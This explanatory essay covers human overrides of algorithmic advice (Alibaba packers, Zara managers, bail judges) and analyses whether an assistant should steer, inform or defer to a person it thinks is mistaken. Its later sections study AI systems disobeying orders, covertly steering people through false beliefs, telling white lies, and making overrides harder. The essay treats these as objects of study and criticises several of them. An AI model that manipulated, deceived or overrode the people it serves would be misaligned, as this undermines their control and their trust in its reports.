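In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells packers which box to use and in what order to pack the items. The original algorithm was designed to waste as little space as possible. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box, and that these departures slowed the work.

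They give two reasons why packers depart from the algorithm's instructions. Sometimes packers have a better solution because they know more than the algorithm, which ignored whether items could fold or compress. In other cases, packers can't carry out the instructions exactly or would rather not try.

The team built a new algorithm that uses machine learning to predict which orders packers are likely to move to a larger box, and recommends a larger box for those orders from the start. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) describes them as orders with a predicted chance of an override above 50%.

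The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and involved 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Sun and colleagues randomly assigned orders either to the original algorithm, which assumes that packers will comply, or to the new one. Among targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and the average packing time fell by 4.5%. In another summary of the experiment, Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022) report that the share fell from 30.1% to 24.5%.

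The original algorithm corresponds to the naive policy, and the new one is an attempt to reach the Stackelberg value. The drop in overrides is weak evidence of a gain by itself, because an algorithm can avoid overrides by recommending what people would do anyway. The time saved is better evidence. But if all of it came from avoided switches, each avoided switch would have saved about 80% of the time it takes to pack an average targeted package (4.5 ÷ 5.7). Larger boxes are probably also quicker to pack for people who would have complied. If so, part of the improvement came from giving more weight to packing time, and an algorithm can do that without predicting what packers will do. A third group of orders, with larger boxes for a random selection of packages, would have separated the two effects.

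Larger boxes also cost more, but the time saved is worth more than the extra material, according to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, a news item from Olin Business School. The news item projects that the new algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

Because Sun and colleagues randomised orders, the same packer could get instructions from both algorithms. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to single recommendations. In the company game, people made better use of identical advice if the earlier advice had been plausible. If packers' trust in the new algorithm carried over to orders from the old one, the experiment would understate the benefit of replacing the old one completely.

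### Why the best plan can be bad advice

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet work out what an algorithm should recommend over many steps to someone who follows each recommendation with a fixed probability θ, which they call the adherence level, and otherwise keeps to old habits. Dieckow and Murena's simulated user behaves similarly.

One of their examples resembles Dieckow and Murena's two forks. It could describe a doctor who usually prescribes an old drug, worth 0.5 to the patient. A new drug is worth 0.55 with the right follow-up treatment and −0.45 with the wrong one, which the doctor would choose out of habit. (These values assume a discount factor of 0.5.) The best advice for a fully compliant doctor is the new drug and the right follow-up. But if the doctor follows each recommendation half the time, a quarter of the patients get the new drug with the wrong follow-up, and the average value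 per patient falls from 0.5 to 0.275. The advice is better than no advice only if the doctor follows each recommendation more than 95% of the time.

When θ is 50%, the algorithm should recommend the old drug. The joint optimum is 0.55, the best advice yields 0.5 and naive advice yields 0.275. The pair loses 0.05 because of the doctor's habits if the algorithm plans for them, and another 0.225 if it doesn't. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which naive advice is worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large amount.

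This happens because one decision affects the next. When decisions are unrelated, the best action is also the best advice whatever θ is, since ignoring it leaves the person no worse off than before. Packing orders are mostly unrelated, so Alibaba would have had no reason to adjust its advice if packers were equally likely to follow every recommendation and lost no time by rejecting one. Predicting overrides can help because packers reject some recommendations more often than others and lose time when they do.

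Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to let the adherence level depend on the situation and the recommended action, and the best advice is still easy to compute. This version fits a driver who sees the car's lane before deciding, with an adherence level of 0 for the fast lane and 1 for the middle lane.

The algorithm doesn't need an exact value of θ, because the best advice stays the same over ranges of θ. Above some level, it is the same as for full adherence. If θ is known only to lie in some range, the algorithm should use the lowest value, which guarantees at least the result for that value. Similarly, the car was safer when it overestimated the driver's fear than when it underestimated it.

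The problem is much harder if the person will change their habits in only a few situations and the algorithm has to prepare for the worst selection of those situations. It is then NP-hard even to estimate closely how badly a given set of recommendations could turn out.

To see how large the losses might be, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet ran two test problems based on earlier research. In one, a machine wears out through eight conditions, ending in a breakdown, and an operator can repair it or wait. For a compliant operator, the best advice is to repair from the fifth condition onwards. In the other, a doctor picks a low, medium or high dose for a patient with one of five levels of illness. The best advice for a compliant doctor is a low dose at the two mildest levels and a high dose at the rest. The table shows how far this advice falls short of the best advice at the worst value of θ:

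| Problem | What the person does unaided | Largest loss from naive advice | Naive advice is best if θ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repairs | 13.34% | 88% |
| Dose | Always low | 6.52% | 82% |
| Dose | Always medium | 0.97% | 51% |
| Dose | Always high | Close to 0 | 20% |

If operators already repair the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most 4.01%, and only about 0.5% when θ is above 35%. So adjusting the advice matters most for people with dangerous habits, because they fall back on those habits whenever they ignore a recommendation.

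### Price recommendations at Zara

The value of the best advice never falls as θ rises, so trying to raise adherence is also worthwhile. The fashion retailer Zara tried to do so for a program that forecasts demand each week and recommends the clearance prices that should bring in the most revenue. A manager for each country can change these prices. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the program raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers' incentive pay was proportional to the revenue they generated, so Zara expected them to follow the program willingly.

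Often they didn't. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, analysed the winter 2010 sale in 56 countries:

| Manager's response to the recommended price | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The program's median recommendation was to leave the price unchanged, while the managers' median choice was a cut of about 20%. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute this to the managers' rule from before the program existed, which was to cut the price of anything that would not sell out before the sale ended. The program would leave some stock unsold if that brought in more revenue. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week that the stock would last was associated with a 2.3% higher probability of an override and 10.8%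 larger overrides.

Zara then showed managers on screen the revenue measure that the program was maximising, but this had no significant effect on adherence. It later added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret, and adherence in franchise countries rose by 9.5 percentage points. The UCLA Anderson Review reports only a slight increase in countries with Zara's own stores and notes that managers there had already begun to take the measure into account.

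Alibaba changed its recommendations to suit its packers, while Zara kept its method for producing recommendations and gave managers a better reason to accept them. The evidence for Zara's approach is weaker because it comes from comparing changes over time between groups that were not randomly assigned.

### Overrides that help

Adherence is worth raising only if the recommendations are better than what people would do instead. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, tested this at a car parts retailer. Merchants overrode the program 71.24% of the time, and their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. But the overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were growing, and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This is likely because merchants have more of an advantage when the program has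 little sales history, a reason Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also mention.

*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern in forecasts at a large retailer. Managers' overrides improved on the program's forecasts when past data were scarce or conditions were uncertain, but could do harm when the managers were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives.

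People also differ in how well they override recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When overriding, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues find suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant private information and were less likely to overreact to striking events. One model of the player worked for everyone in Lunar Lander, but a court that let all its judges override the algorithm would keep the mistakes of most of them, and a court that let none of them override it would lose what the best judges know.

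Parole officers also seem to have reduced reoffending when they chose a higher level of supervision than an algorithm recommended. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) estimated this effect using the random assignment of officers to parolees whose risk scores were close to a cutoff between recommended levels. The result doesn't show that the officers picked the right people, because closer supervision, which costs more, might reduce reoffending for anyone.

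An employer can also suppress overrides, both good and bad. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*, a newsletter item from 2026, reports complaints from managers who had been bypassing a staffing algorithm. Some said it responded to a brief slowdown by recommending staff cuts that made no sense on the warehouse floor. Amazon favoured stricter enforcement in a planning document quoted in the newsletter. In the lane example, a high enough penalty for overriding leads the pair to the joint optimum, but only because the car is right about accidents. The newsletter gives no figures for checking the managers' complaints, but if they are accurate, enforcement would stop managers from correcting the algorithm's mistakes.

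### Mistaken belief, private knowledge or habit

An employer who sees an override often can't tell what caused it. A Zara manager who cuts a price may wrongly believe that the cut will raise revenue, may know that local shoppers have lost interest, may only want empty shelves, or may be following the old rule out of habit. The new display's effect counts against the empty-shelves explanation, since a manager with only that goal would have had no reason to change course after seeing a revenue figure. But the display could have worked either by correcting a belief or by interrupting a habit.

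Predicting what people will do is also not enough for an algorithm that has to decide whether to correct them or defer to them. *Automating the B2B Salesperson* builds a copy of each salesperson by fitting their past prices to what they could see, such as the cost of the material, the size of the order and who the client was. The copy is enough for anticipating a salesperson's response, but it reproduces their expertise and their consistent mistakes in the same way, so it doesn't separate the two.

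Even the adherence rate is hard to interpret. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point out that a manager who accepts the recommended price may already have had it in mind, so the 61% includes an unknown number of cases in which the program made no difference. An employer could learn what overrides are worth on average by carrying out only a random half of them, but this wouldn't show whether a harmful override came from a false belief or a different goal.

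The joint optimum also cannot be observed. At Alibaba, that would require a perfectly informed algorithm and packers who carried out its instructions without difficulty. Researchers can only estimate the optimum with a model. Columbia Business School describes such an estimate for a firm with local price discretion, in which centrally optimised prices for each market would have raised profits by up to 27%. This figure depends on the model being right about how customers respond to prices, and local staff may know more about that than the model captures.

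Field data are more useful for finding out whether people keep overriding. Zara's managers kept to their old rule after the program arrived, although the average manager in the 2010 data had used the program in only one or two sales. Overrides can also become more common with time. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* found that when a pharmacy chain let its store managers set prices, they began to do so only after two months. The Alibaba experiment, by comparison, lasted two weeks. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers kept delaying orders the system recommended and rushing to place orders it didn't.

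Experience can't always end such disagreements. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person learns how good a machine is only from cases where the person acts. For example, a doctor who rejects a machine's recommendation to take a biopsy may never find out whether the machine was right. In some situations, even a rational doctor would never learn how accurate the machine is and would keep overruling it from time to time.

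## What the two gaps imply for an assistant: steer, inform or defer

When a person keeps rejecting good recommendations, an assistant can steer by planning around the person's mistaken model, inform by trying to correct that model, or defer by doing what the person would have chosen. The joint optimum, the Stackelberg value and the naive value let us compare how much these choices are worth, provided that the assistant is right about the world and the person is wrong.

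### The price of correcting a false belief

Dimitrakakis and colleagues favour steering. They describe the leader as trying to assist a misguided follower, and they take the follower's model as given. The loss to disagreement is the part that steering can't recover, so it is the most that a leader that already steers as well as possible can gain by correcting the follower's model. In the lane example, this loss is 1.5 a trip.

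The gain from modelling the driver, 4.2, is the most that a naive car should pay to learn the driver's model. If the naive car corrected the driver's accident figures instead, it would close both gaps at once and gain 5.7. The price of a correction therefore depends on what the car does without it:

| What the car does now | True value | Most that a correction can add |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the fast lane, and the driver overrides (naive) | 2.3 | 5.7 |
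| Takes the slow lane, as the driver would (deferring) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Takes the middle lane | 6 | 2 |
| Uses the best mixture (steering) | 6.5 | 1.5 |

The better the car steers the driver, the less it gains by telling the driver the truth. Suppose the car needs to explain the accident figures only once, because the driver never forgets them, and that doing so lowers its total payoff by 30 in the same units. The naive car makes up the loss by the sixth trip, but the car with the best mixture needs 20 trips. If that car expects only 15 trips and maximizes only this payoff, it will leave the driver mistaken.

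This calculation leaves out the trips the driver makes without the car's help. In an ordinary car, the driver would choose the slow lane and get 3.8 instead of the 8 available in the fast lane. Accurate figures would be worth 4.2 on each of those trips, but the loss to disagreement doesn't include that gain. An assistant that judges information only by its effect on assisted trips will supply too little of it.

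A partial correction can make things worse. Suppose the car truthfully tells the driver that the slow lane is safer than they think, but says nothing about the other lanes. The driver now values the slow lane at 3.8 and overriding at 2.3, so they would override the middle lane, which they still value at 2. The car's best commitment is now to take the slow lane a sixth of the time and the middle lane otherwise, which is worth about 5.6 instead of 6.5. So an assistant that informs has to choose which facts to explain.

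### Finding the right explanation

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats that choice as a search problem. It represents a planner's model as a list of facts about the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The person has a different list. An explanation is a set of edits that bring the person's list closer to the planner's and make the planner's plan look better to the person. The paper calls this process model reconciliation.

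In their example, a robot has to carry a block from one place to another. It must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. The person knows none of this and thinks the tucking is a waste of time. One edit to the person's model, adding that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to make the robot's plan look best.

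That explanation is *complete*, meaning that no other plan looks better to the person afterwards. But it isn't *monotonic*, because learning another true fact could make the plan look wrong again. This would happen if the person learned that moving also requires a lowered torso but didn't know that tucking the arm lowers it. Adding the fact about tucking to the explanation prevents this. The robot could instead list every difference between the models, which is easy to compute but may be far too long to be useful.

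According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), model reconciliation doesn't depend on how the models are represented, so it can also be applied to the driver's accident figures. Telling the driver the true figure for the fast lane is enough. They would then value that lane at 8, and nothing they could learn about the other two lanes would change their mind. The truthful remark about the slow lane left the fast lane looking as bad to them as before.

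The driver doesn't need an accurate figure to stop overriding the fast lane, because lowering their error factor from 5 to 4 would be enough. A complete explanation would have to lower it to 3, so that the fast lane looked like the best choice to them.

The same survey reports that there can be more than one shortest explanation, and that people value some explanations more than others that are equivalent in theory. A planner that counts edits has no way to identify which of them a person will find helpful.

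### Explaining a plan or choosing an expected one

A planner can avoid explanations altogether by choosing a plan that the person already expects. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017), the planner weighs the two approaches against each other. It minimises

(number of facts explained) + α × (extra cost of the plan),

where the extra cost is measured against the planner's best plan, and the chosen plan must look optimal to the person after the explanation. A high α means that wasted effort matters more than a long explanation.

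In one demonstration, a robot has to photograph part of a damaged building for a commander whose map is out of date. Its shortest route uses passages that opened when walls collapsed, and justifying this route requires explaining three changes to the map. It could instead clear rubble from a corridor, which takes more work but leaves only one change to explain.

In a study based on this task, the plans had the following averages:

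| Plan | Facts explained | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the person | None | 16 |

These averages favour the robot's best plan when α is above 0.5, the balanced plan when α is between about 0.13 and 0.5, and the expected plan when α is lower. The thresholds are only rough because the averages come from different sets of maps.

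The 27 participants had to judge whether each plan was optimal and could give up a few points for an explanation. They asked for one about as often with balanced plans as with the robot's best plans, because both looked wrong on the old map. So a balanced plan shortens the explanation but doesn't make the person less likely to want one. Even when the plan was optimal on their own map, people asked about a third of the time. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this partly to people being less reliable than a planner at checking plans.

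In their model the person only watches, so the planner has no reason to steer. If we apply the formula to the lane example, the expected plan is the slow lane, which gives up 4.2, and explaining the fast lane takes one fact. The car should therefore explain if α is above about 0.24. But a car that can steer gives up only 1.5 by not explaining, so it should explain only if α is above about 0.67. For any α between these figures, the car should explain only if it can't steer.

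The search for an explanation can also be slow, because the planner has to solve a new planning problem for every version of the person's model it considers. On one problem with a bartending robot, the search took 19 seconds when the models differed in two facts and about 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

All of this assumes that the person believes the explanation. Zara's managers saw the revenue measure on screen and carried on as before until the company added a reference point. The person also has to remember the explanation, and the most forgetful users that Zhu and colleagues simulated would have forgotten it at once.

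### Deferring to what the person knows

Steering and informing both treat the assistant's model as the better one. In an assistance game, by contrast, the person and the assistant share a reward function that only the person knows, and the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed this idea in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

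Dimitrakakis and colleagues describe the main application of that work as a two-stage game in which the person demonstrates a task and the machine then imitates it. The person should choose the demonstration with the machine's response in mind, which makes the person the leader and the machine the follower. For example, someone who likes both mild and hot dishes might show a cooking robot how to make one of each, even if they only want one today.

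An assistant in this position has a reason to follow orders, because orders carry information about the goal. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined how strong that reason is in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order, though they are more likely to give better orders than worse ones.

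Suppose someone wants the same drink every morning, either coffee or tea, and the robot starts with no idea which. The person orders the right drink 80% of the time, so an obedient robot brings the right drink 80% of the time. A robot that learns from the orders gets the drink right nearly every time as they accumulate. After four orders for coffee and then one for tea, for example, the odds are 64 to 1 that the person wants coffee, so the robot should disobey the fifth order and bring coffee.

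Milli and colleagues prove more generally that a robot acting on its best estimate of a person's preferences never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that blind obedience is optimal only if the person never gives a suboptimal order. In the long run, the robot learns to obey only the orders that are right. People who make more mistakes eventually gain more from the robot, although the robot takes longer to learn from them.

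These results depend on the robot having the right kind of model. Suppose the person wants tea on cold days, which are one day in four, but the robot's model doesn't include temperature. The robot will conclude that the person wants coffee and be wrong on every cold day. It will get the drink right 75% of the time, which is worse than if it had obeyed.

In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, a robot whose model lacked some of those features disobeyed too often and could do worse than an obedient robot. A robot whose model also included irrelevant features obeyed more often than it needed to, but still did better than an obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including more features in the model.

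The robot can also test whether its model is too poor. It obeys the first ten orders even if it disagrees with them. For each order, it finds the preferences that best explain that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. If the model has the right features, they nearly always should. If they often don't, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

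The check can detect a model that fails to explain the person's orders, but a model that passes can still be wrong. For example, either a mistake about accident rates or a stronger dislike of accidents can explain every override of the car.

In the lane example, the driver's goal is known and the disagreement is about accidents, so deferring means taking the slow lane, which wastes 4.2 if the car is right. Deferring makes more sense when the person has information that the assistant lacks, as packers and merchants sometimes do. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe, but also that machines that refuse are sometimes wrong, in which case their operators should not accept the refusal.

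### How sure the assistant has to be

The choice between steering and deferring depends on the probability *p* that the assistant is right. Steering gains 2.7 over deferring if the car's accident figures are correct, and loses 1.5 if the driver's are. Steering is therefore better on average when 2.7*p* > 1.5(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above about 0.36.

Other choices have different thresholds:

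| Choice | Value if the car is right | Value if the driver is right | Beats the slow lane if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow lane (deferring) | 3.8 | 3 | – |
| Middle lane | 6 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Best mixture (steering) | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.36 |
| Fast lane, once the driver is convinced | 8 | 0 | 0.42 |

However, the car should wait until *p* reaches 0.5, rather than 0.36, to switch to the mixture, because the middle lane is better until then. Above 0.5, the fast lane would be better than the mixture if the car could convince the driver. A car that is unsure of its own figures should therefore steer more cautiously than one that is certain, even if it knows the driver's model exactly.

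The threshold of 0.36 applies only if one of the two players is right. If accidents were ten times as common as the car believes, the mixture would be worth −4.75 and the slow lane would be worth 2. If this were the only alternative to the car's figures, the car would need to be at least 71% sure of them before it steered.

The probability must also cover the driver's goal. A driver who really does mind accidents five times as much loses 1.5 from being steered, the same as a driver whose figures are right. So *p* must be the probability that the car has the facts right and that the driver's reluctance comes from a mistake about them. If the car estimates a 60% chance that its figures are right and, if they are, a 50% chance that the driver's reluctance comes from a mistake, *p* is 0.3 and the car should defer.

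### Who could establish the probability

Neither player is well placed to judge how accurate its own model is. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assumption. Dimitrakakis and colleagues assume that the leader's model is correct, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the assistant has an accurate model of the environment and is uncertain only about the user's memory.

Counting accidents is the obvious way to find out who is right about the accident rate. A trip in the fast lane without an accident is slightly more likely if the rate is 1%, as the car believes, than if it is 5%. Someone who starts with even odds would need 54 such trips in a row to become 90% sure that the car is right, and a single accident would cancel the evidence from about 39 of them. One driver may need months to collect this evidence, and longer if the car uses the fast lane only a quarter of the time. A company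 with thousands of cars could collect it in a day.

But the company may profit from the answer, for example if it earns a fee for trips in the fast lane. An outside body with access to the records would be a more credible judge. It would also have to break the results down by type of case, because an assistant that is right on average can still be wrong in important cases. At the car parts retailer, a single probability for all products would have hidden the fact that the merchants' overrides helped with growing products.

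Even when there are no outcomes to count, such as after a doctor decides against a biopsy, the assistant can ask the person. Chakraborti and colleagues describe how someone who hears an explanation may accept it or argue back, and how the argument may change the robot's model. A driver who hears that the accident rate is 1% might reply that roadworks began this morning, which a driver who was only steered would have no reason to mention.

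This gives an uncertain assistant a further reason to explain itself. Compared with steering, convincing the driver to accept the fast lane gains 1.5 if the car is right and loses 1.5 if the driver is right, for an average of 1.5(2*p* − 1), or 0.9 at *p* = 0.8. Finding out who is right gains 1.5 in either case, because the pair would then take the fast lane if the car was right and the slow lane if the driver was. An assistant that is certain of its model sees no difference between persuading the driver and finding out who is right, so it will undervalue a driver who argues.

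### The charge of manipulation

Steering is open to objection even when the assistant is right about the facts. A car that steers its driver relies on the driver holding a belief that is false according to the car's model, and acts so that the driver, following that belief, does what serves the car's objective. Many people would call this manipulation. If the car does it for the driver's own good, it is also paternalism.

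Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find no agreed definition of manipulation but identify four elements that definitions draw on. Two are an incentive to influence the person and intent, in the limited sense that the system plans around how its influence serves its objective. The other two are harm and covertness, the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to influence them.

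A car that computes its best commitment has the incentive and, in this limited sense, the intent. Whether it does harm depends on the comparison. Compared with a trip in a car that defers, the steered trip is actually worth 2.7 more, but the driver expects it to be worth 1.5 less. Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence with good results may still be harmful if it bypasses a person's deliberation. They cite the debate over nudges, such as changing a form's default so that more people register as organ donors.

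Designers could remove an assistant's incentive to steer people. One method that Carroll and colleagues describe is to have the system plan as if its actions had no influence on the person. In the lane example, such a car would play the naive policy and forgo the gain of 4.2 from modelling the follower. A car that deliberately defers gives up only 2.7, so deferring respects the driver at a smaller loss than ignoring the car's influence on them.

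Defenders of steering can reply that a commitment is open. The theory requires the follower to know the leader's policy, whereas a trick usually depends on concealment. Carroll and colleagues argue that someone who knows about an influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, not manipulated. In the model, the car could also announce why it chose its mixture without changing the driver's response, which depends only on the policy. The adviser who gave people a wrong figure for the chance of a shared birthday could not have announced the reason for doing so.

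This reply has limits, because a driver can know how often the car uses the fast lane without knowing that the car calculated that frequency from the driver's fears. Openness also may not be enough. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but gives guilt trips as a case where relying on it can backfire, because the target may be well aware of what is happening.

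Informing can also be manipulative or dishonest. Carroll and colleagues note that true statements can manipulate, as when someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about recent crashes. Model reconciliation can produce lies if the planner drops the rule that every edit must be true. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant that tells white lies to get its user to eat healthily. Optimizing for short explanations may lead a planner to lie, because one false statement can replace several true ones.

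Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 people online about such cases. In their scenarios, a team of two searches for earthquake victims. In one, a searcher explains a roundabout route by falsely saying that a door is blocked, because the true explanation is longer. In another, a searcher blocks a teammate's path so that the teammate will unlock a door the searcher needs. Some participants judged a person who misled a human teammate, some a robot that misled a human teammate, and some a person who misled a robot.

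Opinion was split between for and against, with little in between. People judged a robot that misled a person no more harshly than a person who did the same, but they were more tolerant when the victim was a robot. For the false explanation and the blocked path, support fell when participants learned that the teammate would find out. This fits the idea that openness matters, though most of the questions were about lies and all were hypothetical. No question covered a policy that the teammate knew in advance.

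### Shared goals and the right to override

A second reply is that the car and the driver have the same goal. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines manipulation by AI as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. By this definition, a car that openly pursues a fast and safe trip isn't manipulating anyone, but it would be if it secretly collected a fee for each trip in the fast lane.

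But neither the driver nor the car can check the other's goal by watching. Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people what influence they want, and asking again afterwards whether they approve of the change. A mistaken driver who learned the true accident rates would presumably approve of having been steered, and a driver who minds accidents more would not. However, a driver who has learned the true rates no longer needs steering, so asking in advance is more practical. A driver might agree to let the car sometimes take lanes they wouldn't choose, much as a student asks a teacher to choose the next exercises.

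The third reply is that the driver can always override. This does protect the driver, since no commitment they accept can be worth less to them, by their own model, than overriding. However, the best commitment pushes them down to exactly that level. How much protection they have depends on the effort that overriding takes:

| Effort of overriding | Value of the best steering if the car is right | Value of the same trip if the driver is right |
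|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 |

If overriding takes no effort, the driver will reject everything except the slow lane, and steering achieves no more than deferring. So the entire 2.7 that steering gains over deference in this example comes from the driver's reluctance to make the effort to override. This isn't true of every game. In the first pump example, the engineer gains by hiding a coin toss, and the operator has nothing to override.

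A designer could also raise the effort of overriding from 1.5 to 3, without steering any better or explaining anything. The table shows that this adds 1.5 to the trip's value if the car is right, the same amount as correcting the driver's beliefs, and it needs neither evidence nor consent. If the driver is right, however, the trip is then worth nothing. Carroll and colleagues distinguish coercion from manipulation partly by whether the person is left with only one acceptable option, and a designer who keeps making the override harder is moving towards that. The right to override is therefore a good defence of steering only if someone other than the assistant's maker decides how much effort overriding takes.
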